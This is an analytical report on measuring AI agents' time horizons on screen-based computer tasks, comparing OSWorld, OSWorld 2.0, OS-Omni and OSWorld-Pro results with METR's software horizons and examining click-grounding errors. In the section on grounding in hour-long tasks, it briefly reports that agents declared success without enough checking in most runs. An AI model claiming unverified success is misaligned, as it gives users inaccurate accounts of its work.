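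The three gap sizes are compatible because they compare different things. The software and reasoning horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200, and the ratio depends on which of them is the reference. METR's own software tasks gave a horizon of 100 minutes. Dividing that by 50 gives two minutes, by 40 gives two and a half, and by 100 gives one, so "about two minutes" is a round figure within that range.

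The worked example fits this range. Its horizon of 107 seconds is 56 times shorter than the 100-minute reference, and slopes of 0.3 and 1 change that factor to 82 and 48. With a reference of 50 minutes the factor would be 28, and with 200 minutes it would be 113. For a score in the low forties, the choice of reference changes the gap more than the choice of slope does.

The horizon on WebArena depends mostly on which human completion times are used. OpenAI's reported score of 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent gives a horizon 1.46 times the length of a typical task. That is 52 seconds using the median human time of 35 seconds from Xie and colleagues, or 161 seconds using the average of 110 seconds from Zhou and colleagues. The 100-minute horizon for software is 116 times the first estimate and 37 times the second. The 37-fold gap is probably too small, because it is based on an average instead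 of a median. METR used neither of these human times.

Human times for the other benchmarks were often rougher than those for computer use. Students had attempted every OSWorld task, but for LiveCodeBench, Kwa used the approximate times that similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard ones. For AIME, an American maths contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes. He also assumed that a strong contestant would get it right only 10% of the time. Dividing 24 minutes by that success rate, as for OSWorld, gives four hours. This correction adds 38% to the time for an OSWorld task but can make a maths question count as ten times longer, which explains some of the gap between computer use and maths.

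The comparison with METR's software tasks avoids that problem because METR got most of those times by timing professionals. The gap would have been wider if METR had also corrected the times for failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler's increase of 28 to 47% for such failures would widen the worked example's gap from 56-fold to between 72- and 83-fold.

METR estimated that software and reasoning horizons doubled every two to six months. Similar growth on screen-based tasks and a lag of about two years are consistent with the 50-fold gap. That gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months per doubling, the rate METR had seen on software since 2024. At seven months per doubling, METR's longer software trend, they would take more than three years.

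If both horizons keep doubling at the same pace, the lag will stay constant and the horizon on screen tasks will remain 50 times shorter, though it will become more useful as it grows. METR said it could not predict whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because OSWorld was its only clear example of such a domain.

### METR's caveats

METR called its uncertainty about OSWorld high because OSWorld was the only benchmark in its domain, even though METR also reported WebArena. Agents can read the text of web pages in WebArena, and their horizon there is also short, so a weakness specific to images is unlikely to be the whole explanation. METR made the same point about inaccurate mouse clicks, its tentative explanation for the OSWorld result. But two benchmarks are too few to establish how much horizons vary across the rest of computer use, and neither contains much specialised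 office software or any work that takes hours.

The leaderboards mixed agents with very different harnesses. On its software tasks, METR gave each model enough computing power for its performance to level off, whereas developers who submit to a leaderboard choose their own inputs, step limits and number of attempts. Some OSWorld entries paired the main model with a small one that located items on the screen. METR dated each entry by the release of its main model, so improvements in harnesses appear in the trend as improvements in models. A strong model that nobody had submitted with a good harness also appears weaker than it was.

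The same product can get different horizons depending on which score is used. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored about 38% on OSWorld according to OpenAI and 31.3% according to XLANG Lab. In the simplified example, these scores correspond to horizons of 88 and 62 seconds. This 40% difference is small compared with a 50-fold gap, but it equals two months of progress at METR's doubling times.

METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It had no data on the size of this difference. If the difference is larger for office work on a screen than for programming, the real gap between the two is wider than the measured one.

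Finally, OSWorld covers a narrow range of task lengths. METR's software tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, while most OSWorld tasks take a student less than three minutes. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper reports that OSWorld tasks average fewer than 30 agent steps. This was a fairly minor problem in 2025, because the 107-second horizon fell within the range of OSWorld's task lengths and the calculation needed little extrapolation.

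Since then, the leading scores have moved into the part of the table where the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. The method would give a horizon of anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours for these scores, and only longer tasks can narrow that range.

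## Hour-long screen tasks and the size of the gap in 2026

OSWorld 2.0 has tasks long enough to estimate the time horizons of current agents. According to XLANG Lab, its median task takes about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld. In the first tests, in June 2026, the best agent finished 20.6% of the 108 tasks. With METR's 2025 method, that score implies a horizon of roughly 20 minutes, and scores from later in the summer imply 40 to 75 minutes. METR had already estimated the longest horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more.

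### What the tasks involve

In one task, the user has attended a machine learning conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to submit the expense claim. The reimbursement guidelines are open in a word processor, and a browser has tabs for an email service, a bank and the expense system. The agent has to read the guidelines first, because they contain the account code for each type of expense. The receipts are in the inbox, and some show several plausible amounts. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, which the agent must match to a charge at the bank. The form also requires an employee number that appears only in an earlier claim. A new email that changes the details can arrive mid-task.

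One agent took 493 steps on this task. It read the account codes at step 9, opened the earlier claim at step 139 and checked the bank at step 249. At step 274 it ran a Python script to build three attachments, and it submitted the claim at step 492. It earned 76% of the points and lost the rest over the location for a daily allowance and a few missing images.

XLANG Lab hosts the email service, the bank, the expense system and 28 other websites itself. Each site starts from a saved state, so the redesigns and robot checks that broke tasks in the original OSWorld can't affect them. Some tasks include a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from facts prepared for the task. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, including the files and the checks. They rejected tasks that were long only because they were repetitive or combined unrelated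 errands.

The test software checks the final state of the machine and the websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A language model judges the checkpoints that ordinary code can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and these carry 11.5% of the total score. The results include binary completion, which is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passed, and a partial score, which is the average share of points earned per task. Epoch AI uses binary completion in its chart of the benchmark. A time horizon also requires it, because it counts each attempt as either a success or a failure.

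With 27 checkpoints, binary completion is sensitive to small scoring errors. If one checkpoint in a hundred, at random, wrongly rejected correct work, about a quarter of the tasks would be impossible to complete in full. XLANG Lab looked for such errors by having people and several agents attempt every task, but at least one remained. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 found that the user's financial certificate showed too little money, requested a new one and submitted the application, but lost points because of how the checker standardised the data.

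The human times are estimates, not stopwatch measurements. Two annotators independently assigned each task a range such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours", and XLANG Lab took the geometric mean of the midpoints of the two ranges. A task that both annotators put at two to five hours therefore counts as three and a half hours, even if it takes two. Errors of this size matter more for any single horizon, which is proportional to the human times, than for the trend.

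### Completion by task length

XLANG Lab sorted the tasks into five groups by human completion time and reported binary completion for four agents. Each agent worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
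| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No agent finished any of the 17 longest tasks. But the groups are small, so one task changes a percentage by four to six points. The percentages in GPT-5.5's column correspond to six, four, four, one and zero completed tasks.

Success hardly depends on task length up to about two hours. If typical tasks in the first and third groups take 25 and 110 minutes, GPT-5.5's slope between them is only about 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also have slopes below 0.25, the level at which METR considered a benchmark unsuitable for measuring horizons. GPT-5.5's shallow slope can't hold for shorter tasks, because it would put the model's 50% horizon at 35 seconds, while frontier agents pass 79% to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks, which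 typically take people about two minutes.

The flat stretch may be due to chance in a small sample. If GPT-5.5 had completed two tasks in the third group instead of four, the slope would be about 0.6. A curve fitted to all five groups, with typical times of 25, 65, 110, 150 and 230 minutes, also gives GPT-5.5 a slope of about 0.6, give or take 0.25. The same fit gives 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rough calculations from the published percentages are consistent with the slope of 0.6 that METR took from software tasks.

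Some failures probably had little to do with task length. GPT-5.5 labelled what went wrong in each run, and people verified the labels. For the three strongest agents, about 40% of runs were labelled as having a plausible mismatch between what the agent appeared to achieve and what the scoring recorded, for example after a session expired. A run can have several labels, so these mismatches didn't necessarily cause the failures. Where they did, they lowered completion on short tasks too, which flattens the curve and makes the horizon look shorter.

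XLANG Lab also compared the difficulty of each task for people and for agents. Of the tasks that take a person under 30 minutes, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Of those longer than two hours, 76.3% were hard. The researchers attribute the difficulty of short tasks to steps people find effortless, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen or checking an edited video by watching it. They conclude that the horizon trends found in software "transfer only partially" to computer use.

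The 11.1% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The percentages could come from one task out of nine, or two out of 18. XLANG Lab also called a task easy only if five agents averaged a partial score above 70%, and two of the five, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, average about 22% over the whole benchmark. If those two scored 22% on a task, the five-agent average would be 69% even with perfect scores from the other three. The finding therefore reflects this mix of agents more than the best ones. The moving pop-up is better evidence, because the obstacle there is clearly not the task's length.

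### Scores since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly over the summer of 2026, but few are directly comparable. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading. Some companies report scores only for a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and most ran the tests themselves. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark's development, keeps a separate leaderboard that includes both scores.

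| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, a co-developer of the benchmark |
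| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google, August release, offline subset, best of three runs |

The offline subset seems to have a modest effect on scores. GPT-5.6 Sol has a partial score of 62.7% in Snorkel AI's run and 65.7% in OpenAI's run on the August offline subset. The modified test for Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to assess. Mengqi Yuan, who led the OSWorld 2.0 project, put the model's binary completion above 45% in a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026) the day after the model's launch, while Steel.dev gives 41.7%. OpenAI left the modified result out of its comparison table.

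Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, once completing 44.33% of tasks and once 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's own partial score for the model, an average of five runs, is 70.6%, which is closer to the lower entry's partial score of 68.3% than to the higher entry's 77.7%. The higher entry may also leave out some tasks. If 44.33% comes from a single run, it must represent 43 of 97 tasks, and counting the other 11 tasks as failures would reduce it to 39.8%.

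The step limit affects some agents more than others. Claude Opus 4.7, which takes one action per step, completed 4.6% of tasks with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5, which can take several actions per step, completed 13.0% at all three limits. GPT-5.5's partial score stops rising at 300 steps in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). The 500-step limit therefore seems to have lowered these two agents' scores only slightly, unlike the 15-step limit that Xie and colleagues set in 2024.

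In late November, Steel.dev's list had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Snorkel AI's copy of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, with 46.9%. That score is weak evidence of its skill with a screen, because graphical software was listed as the main tool for only about a third of the public tasks in the test's original version.

### Horizons recalculated for 2026

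The following horizons are rough calculations using METR's 2025 shortcut, and neither METR nor XLANG Lab published them. They treat every original OSWorld task as 155 seconds long, as in the earlier worked example, and every OSWorld 2.0 task as 96 minutes long.

| Agent and score | Horizon if β = 0.3 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified | 109 minutes | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
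| Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, 31.4% on OSWorld 2.0 | 16 minutes | 39 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 | 57 minutes | 74 minutes | 82 minutes |

Neither benchmark alone gives a reliable horizon for Claude Opus 4.8. The original OSWorld's tasks are too easy for it and OSWorld 2.0's are too hard, so both estimates depend heavily on the assumed slope. A wrong slope pushes the two estimates in opposite directions, and they agree only at a slope of about 0.57, which gives a horizon of 19 minutes. This comparison is the best available check on METR's assumption for computer use because its tasks differ in length by a factor of 37.

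The check assumes that the two suites differ only in task length, but OSWorld 2.0 also uses more specialised software and stricter scoring. Epoch AI's audit also found serious errors in about 10% of the repaired OSWorld tasks. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the model's success rate on the rest would be about 93%, and both suites would fit a slope of 0.75 and a horizon of 28 minutes. A horizon of 20 to 30 minutes is therefore plausible for mid-2026, unlike the table's extremes of 4 and 109 minutes.

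Claude Opus 5's higher score is close enough to 50% that the slope has little effect on its horizon, which depends mainly on which of the two entries is right. Accounting for the spread of task lengths, using the typical times assumed above for the five groups, shortens Claude Opus 5's horizon from 74 minutes to about 64 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 20 minutes to about 15.

Partial scores can't replace binary completion rates in this calculation. Simular Sai and one run of Claude Opus 5 at a lower effort setting both have partial scores of about 73%, but they completed 28% and 33% of the tasks, which gives horizons of 33 and 43 minutes. Using 73% as the completion rate would give about five hours. GPT-6 Astra has a similar partial score of 72.6%, so its horizon on these tasks may also be around 40 minutes, but OpenAI would have to publish its binary completion rate to confirm or refute that.

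### Phones, Macs and personal desktops

OSWorld 2.0 runs on Linux, like its predecessor. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, with 12 tasks that combine a desktop and a phone. The agents saw only screenshots. People new to the tasks averaged 201 seconds and 68 steps per task and succeeded on 76.5% of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 201 of the 300 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 200, about 67% each.

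The agents' success varied far more by platform than the people's did.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

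Applying the 2025 shortcut to the average time of 201 seconds gives Claude Opus 5.5 a horizon of about two minutes on iOS and four on macOS. Both scores are near 50%, so the slope hardly affects these estimates. On an iPhone, the best agents of autumn 2026 had about the same horizon as METR had estimated for the best desktop agents in spring 2025. The same calculation gives Claude Opus 5.5 about 26 minutes on Linux, but that estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a score of 85% on such short tasks.

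A horizon measured on Linux therefore overstates what an agent can do on other systems. Part of the difference may come from the harness, however, because Shen and colleagues showed each model only its three most recent steps and screenshots. That is little context for a task of 68 steps, and a company's own product may let the agent remember more. Each platform's result also comes from 48 tasks, so one task changes the score by about two percentage points.

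Human time may be a weaker guide to difficulty in OS-Omni than in OSWorld. People made about one move every three seconds in OS-Omni, compared with one every seven or eight seconds in the original OSWorld, according to figures cited by Shen and colleagues. They compare an average of 201 seconds for OS-Omni with a median of 112 for OSWorld, so the difference in length is probably smaller than it seems. Most of the added difficulty for an agent comes from the number of actions.

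MyPCBench, another suite from 2026, tests agents on a desktop filled with one fictional person's files and accounts. XLANG Lab reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 45.8 steps per task on MyPCBench, compared with 253 on OSWorld 2.0. MyPCBench tasks therefore seem to fall between the two generations of OSWorld in length, but estimating a time horizon would also require human completion times.

### The gap with software

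If screen horizons had grown from two minutes in March 2025 at the pace of software horizons, they would have reached 27 minutes by June 2026 with a doubling every four months, or nine minutes with a doubling every seven. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of 17 to 20 minutes falls between those two figures. By late July, when Claude Opus 5 was available, the faster rate would have given 32 minutes. Claude Opus 5's estimates of 39 and 74 minutes are both higher, so screen horizons seem to have grown at least as fast as software horizons.

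No model has both a screen horizon on OSWorld 2.0 and a published software horizon. METR's May 2026 log had no software horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and its highest value was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Dividing 16 hours by Claude Opus 4.8's 20-minute screen horizon gives a 48-fold gap, almost the same as the 50-fold gap METR found for March 2025. Using Claude Opus 5's two estimates instead gives 25-fold and 13-fold gaps.

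Those last two ratios are too small because they compare a model from July with a software horizon from May that was only a lower limit. If software horizons kept doubling every four months, they would have reached about 25 hours by late July, and the ratios would be 38 and 20. The gap on Linux desktops was therefore probably 20- to 50-fold in mid-2026. It may have narrowed since 2025, but most of the evidence for that comes from Claude Opus 5's higher score, which is the least certain. On iOS the gap was still in the hundreds.

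The narrowing is easier to see when the gap is measured as a lag in time. METR's revised software horizons were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 minutes for o3, both of which it first measured in April 2025. The higher estimate for Claude Opus 5, 74 minutes, falls between them, which would put screen-based agents about 15 months behind, compared with two years in 2025. The lower estimate of 39 minutes would make the lag somewhat longer.

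The two horizons rely on human times obtained in different ways, which could widen or narrow the gap. METR mostly timed professionals who were new to each task, while OSWorld 2.0 uses estimates from annotators who knew its tasks and had studied the software. Someone new to the expense system might need twice as long as the annotators assumed. If that held for every task, each OSWorld 2.0 horizon would double and the gap with software tasks would halve.

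## Errors in finding and clicking the right thing on screen

One proposed cause of the gap between screen and software horizons is that agents click in the wrong place. A text agent can save a file with a command, but a computer-use agent has to find the Save button on the screen and click it. In 2024, most failed runs on OSWorld contained clicks that missed their target. The strongest models of 2026 rarely misclick, yet in mid-2026 screen horizons were still 20 to 50 times shorter than software horizons. Misclicks held back agents in 2024 and still hold back some weaker models, but they explain little of the remaining gap.

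### From a screenshot to a click

The harness usually shrinks the screenshot to a size that suits the model. The model's image encoder then cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch, or each block of four neighbouring patches, into a list of numbers. The language model processes these together with the instruction. It chooses an element, often describing it in its reasoning ("the Save icon at the left of the toolbar"), and writes a pair of coordinates. The harness converts these back to the full-size screen and clicks there. The model can choose the wrong element, or choose the right one and misjudge its position.

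Small targets make the second mistake likely. A 16-pixel icon on a screen 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to about 11 pixels when the harness scales the image to a width of 1,280. On a 4K screen, 3,840 pixels wide, it shrinks to about five. If the encoder merges patches into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, the 11-pixel icon fills about 15% of one block, and the rest of the block covers whatever is next to the icon. A click aimed at the icon's centre misses if it is off by more than about five pixels in the shrunken image, or 0.4% of the image's width. A button 200 pixels wide on the original screen allows an error about 12 times as large.

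Larger images help, but they take more computation to process. With blocks of that size, a 1,280 by 720 pixel screenshot becomes about 1,200 blocks and a 4K screenshot about 10,600, and the agent sends a new screenshot at every step. Xie and colleagues found that higher resolution improved agents' results on OSWorld but made the inputs much longer.

### The click-error hypothesis

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures from their 2024 tests and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. In July 2025, METR cited this figure when it suggested poor tooling as a possible reason for the short horizon on computer use. METR wrote that the failures were "due to" inaccurate clicks, but the finding doesn't establish that, because a failed run can contain a missed click that didn't cause the failure.

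If an agent makes ten clicks in a run and each has a 13% chance of missing, about 75% of its runs will contain at least one miss, even if the agent corrects every miss. Showing that misses cause failures would require at least comparing how often they occur in successful and failed runs. Xie and colleagues also reported that agents tended to repeat actions, knew little about particular programs and handled unexpected windows poorly. An agent lost for one of these reasons would keep clicking and add misses to a run that was already failing.

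### Methods that improved aim

Experiments that gave agents help with aiming provide stronger evidence for the hypothesis. One method draws a numbered box around each element, so that the model only has to name a number. Another supplies the accessibility tree, with the position of each element. Xie and colleagues found that both methods could help but also misled some models. Both also depend on the software that lists the elements, because an agent can't pick a button that the list leaves out. *Agent S* (2024) describes an agent that used text recognition on the screenshot to fill in such omissions.

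A third method splits the work between two models. The main model describes the element in words, and a smaller model trained for visual grounding returns its coordinates. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 27.0% on OSWorld with such a grounding model. A year earlier, the best agent using only screenshots had scored 5.80%. Better grounding probably accounts for a good part of the increase, but perhaps not all of it, because the main models differ. By METR's shortcut, a score of 27.0% gives a horizon of about 50 seconds.

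The same paper introduced OSWorld-G, which tests how well a model locates targets on screen, separately from an agent's other skills. It pairs screenshots from earlier OSWorld runs with instructions, and counts an answer as correct when the model's coordinates fall inside a box that an annotator drew around the target. The annotators knew the software well and checked their boxes in the real programs, which took about half an hour per example. LLM Stats' *OSWorld-G*, a page that collects published scores, lists one result, 68.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B, which Alibaba reported for its own model.

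*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) applies a similar test to professional software, such as engineering design, video editing and data analysis programs, where icons are small and crowded. The benchmark covers 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, hit 26.8% of the targets without help.

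*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) raised that score to 38.7% by training the model to narrow its focus in stages. The same method reached 52.8% when it started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance had already trained to operate screens. The method needed about 18,500 training examples, while a competing model of the same size used about 10 million.

Zooming in works because it undoes the shrinking. If an agent crops a strip 960 pixels wide from a 4K screen and enlarges it to 1,280, the 16-pixel icon appears 21 pixels wide instead of five. Each crop requires an extra call to the model. The model also has to choose a region that contains the target.

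A 53% hit rate on ScreenSpot-Pro may understate an agent's accuracy in ordinary use, because the benchmark concentrates on dense professional screens and many everyday targets are larger. In a real task, an agent can also see from the next screenshot that it missed, and try again.

### How often clicks fail in 2026

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, measures clicks inside whole tasks. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that mostly have to be completed in order. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation. Its 13 subgoals include adding a bar chart to the spreadsheet and then placing the chart on a slide.

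Annotators labeled each step of recorded runs with the subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They produced 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours. Wang and colleagues used the labels to choose a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge new runs. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model completed every feasible subgoal, and the share of its clicks, key presses and pointer drags or moves that advanced a subgoal.

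| Model | Tasks completed | Useful clicks | Useful keyboard actions | Useful drags and moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 92.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 73.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 83.1% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 54.8% | 38.7% |
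| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 79.3% | 51.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 78.2% | 24.2% |

The strongest models click at least as well as they type. Claude Opus 4.8's clicks and key presses are useful equally often, and GPT-5.6 Sol's clicks are useful more often than its key presses. MiniMax M3's key presses, however, advance a subgoal twice as often as its clicks, and Wang and colleagues found it repeatedly missing the button that closes a window. They rarely saw such errors from Claude or GPT-5.6.

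Wang and colleagues don't report what share of errors are click errors, but their figures give a rough upper limit. All types of click together made up 60% of the actions in the annotated runs. If each model used the same mix of actions, clicks would account for about 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's unproductive steps, 49% of Claude Opus 5's and 73% of MiniMax M3's. The share of actual misses is lower, because a click that hits its target still counts as unproductive if the agent is only rechecking finished work. The judge is also less reliable on progress than on completion. It matched the human verdict on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, but its agreement score on whether a step made progress was 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for a second person.

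Accurate clicks don't guarantee finished tasks. Between 82% and 87% of clicks by Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were useful, but these models completed 32%, 59% and 75% of the tasks, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 clicked and dragged much better than Claude Opus 4.7, an improvement Wang and colleagues attribute to deliberate training, but it completed only about three more of the 305 tasks. It took about 67 steps per task, compared with about 99 for Opus 4.7. Better aim seems to have improved this model family's speed more than its completion rate.

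Most missed clicks are probably easy to correct. Claude Opus 4.8 takes 67 steps per task and 60% of them are clicks, so it makes about 40 clicks per task, of which three on average achieve nothing. If a single failed click were enough to fail a task, the model would complete about 4% of tasks instead of 78%.

Unfamiliar screens may cause some of the weaker models' trouble. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks that use rarely tested applications, but only 10.1% of those on less common versions of Linux with different desktops. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 81.2% to 74.7%. MiniMax M3 also scored 75.2% on the original OSWorld, so a good result on that benchmark's familiar desktop doesn't guarantee reliable clicking elsewhere.

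### Grounding problems in hour-long tasks

XLANG Lab labelled the faults in its OSWorld 2.0 runs. The label for visual grounding problems covers missed clicks and cases where an agent misreads the layout, mistakes one element for another or overlooks which item is selected. The table shows these labels alongside the number of runs in which the agent made meaningful use of the visible interface, clicking and typing as a person would. Each agent attempted 108 tasks.

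| Agent | Runs with a grounding problem | Runs using the visible interface | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 (20.4%) | 29 (26.9%) | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 (46.3%) | 87 (80.6%) | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 (52.8%) | 75 (69.4%) | 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | 66 (61.1%) | 73 (67.6%) | 5 |

GPT-5.5 has the fewest grounding problems largely because it uses the visible interface less often. In 71.3% of its runs it worked mainly through code, files or direct requests to an application, and an agent that edits a spreadsheet's file never has to click on a cell. If grounding problems arose only in runs that used the visible interface, they affected 76% of those runs for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Opus 4.7. That assumption may not hold, but GPT-5.5's low total is clearly not evidence that it is better at finding and clicking things on screen.

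Claude Opus 4.7 had more than twice as many runs with grounding problems as GPT-5.5, yet it completed one more task. XLANG Lab also marked 45 tasks that depend on precise visual positions, for example in layout or geometry. GPT-5.5 completed 5 of these and 9 of the other 63, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 6 and 9. These numbers are small, and an agent can sometimes avoid the visual work by writing code, but a severe weakness in grounding should have produced a larger difference between the two groups of tasks.

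Other faults in the same runs also limit how much better grounding could help. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 stopped too early, or declared success without enough checking, in 90 of its 108 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 86. That leaves 18 and 22 runs without this fault. If those include the 14 and 15 tasks the agents completed, better grounding alone might have fixed at most four and seven failed runs. By METR's shortcut, fixing all of them would lengthen GPT-5.5's horizon from about 11 minutes to 15, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 12 to 20. The gain would be larger if agents sometimes stop early because they misread the screen.

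Even strong agents still make some visual errors. GPT-5.5 failed an interactive puzzle because it couldn't reliably find the pieces and drag them into place. Claude Opus 4.7, asked to black out every spider in a video of a game, missed one and covered parts of the background. The spider task is harder than locating a labelled button because the agent has to recognise what a picture shows and judge whether an edit worked. Clicks that miss because the screen changed after the screenshot are a separate problem of timing.

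Agents also spend a lot of their effort reading the screen. XLANG Lab divided runs into five-step stretches and found that visual grounding was the most common activity, accounting for 15.5% of stretches, compared with 10.1% for carrying out actions.

### Agents that read the page as text

Results on WebArena suggest that poor aim is not the main reason for short horizons. The agents Zhou and colleagues tested picked elements by number and never had to aim, yet the best of them failed most of the tasks. METR's horizon for WebArena was also about as short as the one for OSWorld. Some of the agents' mistakes, such as giving up on feasible tasks, involved no aiming.

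The best agent in the 2024 OSWorld results read the accessibility tree as text, so it could copy a button's position from a list, but it still failed seven in every eight tasks.

Some agents in METR's WebArena data did have to aim their clicks, because the leaderboard accepted any kind of input. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, for example, worked from screenshots. This makes the 2025 comparison weaker evidence against the hypothesis, but aiming errors can't explain the failures of the agents Zhou and colleagues tested, which read pages as text.

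Another reply is that text is a poor substitute for sight, because the list of elements is long and often badly labelled. An agent may click element 1582 accurately when it should have chosen element 1528. This reasonably supports the broader claim that agents understand interfaces badly, but not the claim that they aim badly, because a better grounding model would not help an agent that chooses the wrong button.

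The two benchmarks could also have short horizons for different reasons. People finish many WebArena tasks in well under a minute, partly because they take in a page at a glance, and the same score gives a shorter horizon when people are faster. Poor aim could then be the main cause on the desktop but not on the web. This is possible, but it would be a coincidence for two separate causes to produce gaps of about the same size at the same time. It also implies that the desktop gap should shrink a great deal once agents can aim well, yet Claude Opus 4.8 aims well and its gap with software was still about 50-fold.

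## Mouse and keyboard against code and tool calls

METR tentatively attributed the short screen horizons of 2025 to poor tooling, which includes the action interface as well as inaccurate clicking. An agent with a mouse and keyboard has to break every job into small visible moves, while a text agent can do many of the same jobs with one script. When several research groups gave the same model both kinds of interface, some models finished about twice as many tasks, but models that already handled a screen well gained little. The 20- to 50-fold gap of mid-2026 was also measured on agents that could already open a terminal and run scripts.

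### One spreadsheet edit, two ways

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to tidy a list of movie titles and put the clean versions in the 28 cells from C2 to C29 of a spreadsheet. An agent that sends one action per step can do this in nine steps. It clicks on C2, types a formula that removes extra spaces and corrects the capitals, and presses Enter. It then clicks on C2 again, copies it, clicks on C3, Shift-clicks on C29, pastes and saves. After every action the harness takes a new screenshot and calls the model again, although most of these screenshots contain nothing the agent needs. An agent that types the formula into each cell instead of copying it needs 58 steps, because it has to type the formula and press Enter 28 times each, in addition to the first click and the save.

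A text agent needs about three steps. It finds the file, runs a few lines of Python that clean every title and save the result, and checks the output. It would need the same number of steps for 28,000 titles.

Sending several actions together gives some of the same saving without code. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, GPT-6 Astra completed the movie-title task with a mouse and keyboard in all five runs. One run took seven steps and 97 seconds because the agent entered separate formulas for successive rows. Another, in which the agent selected all 28 cells, filled them with a single formula and saved the file, took two steps and 40 seconds.

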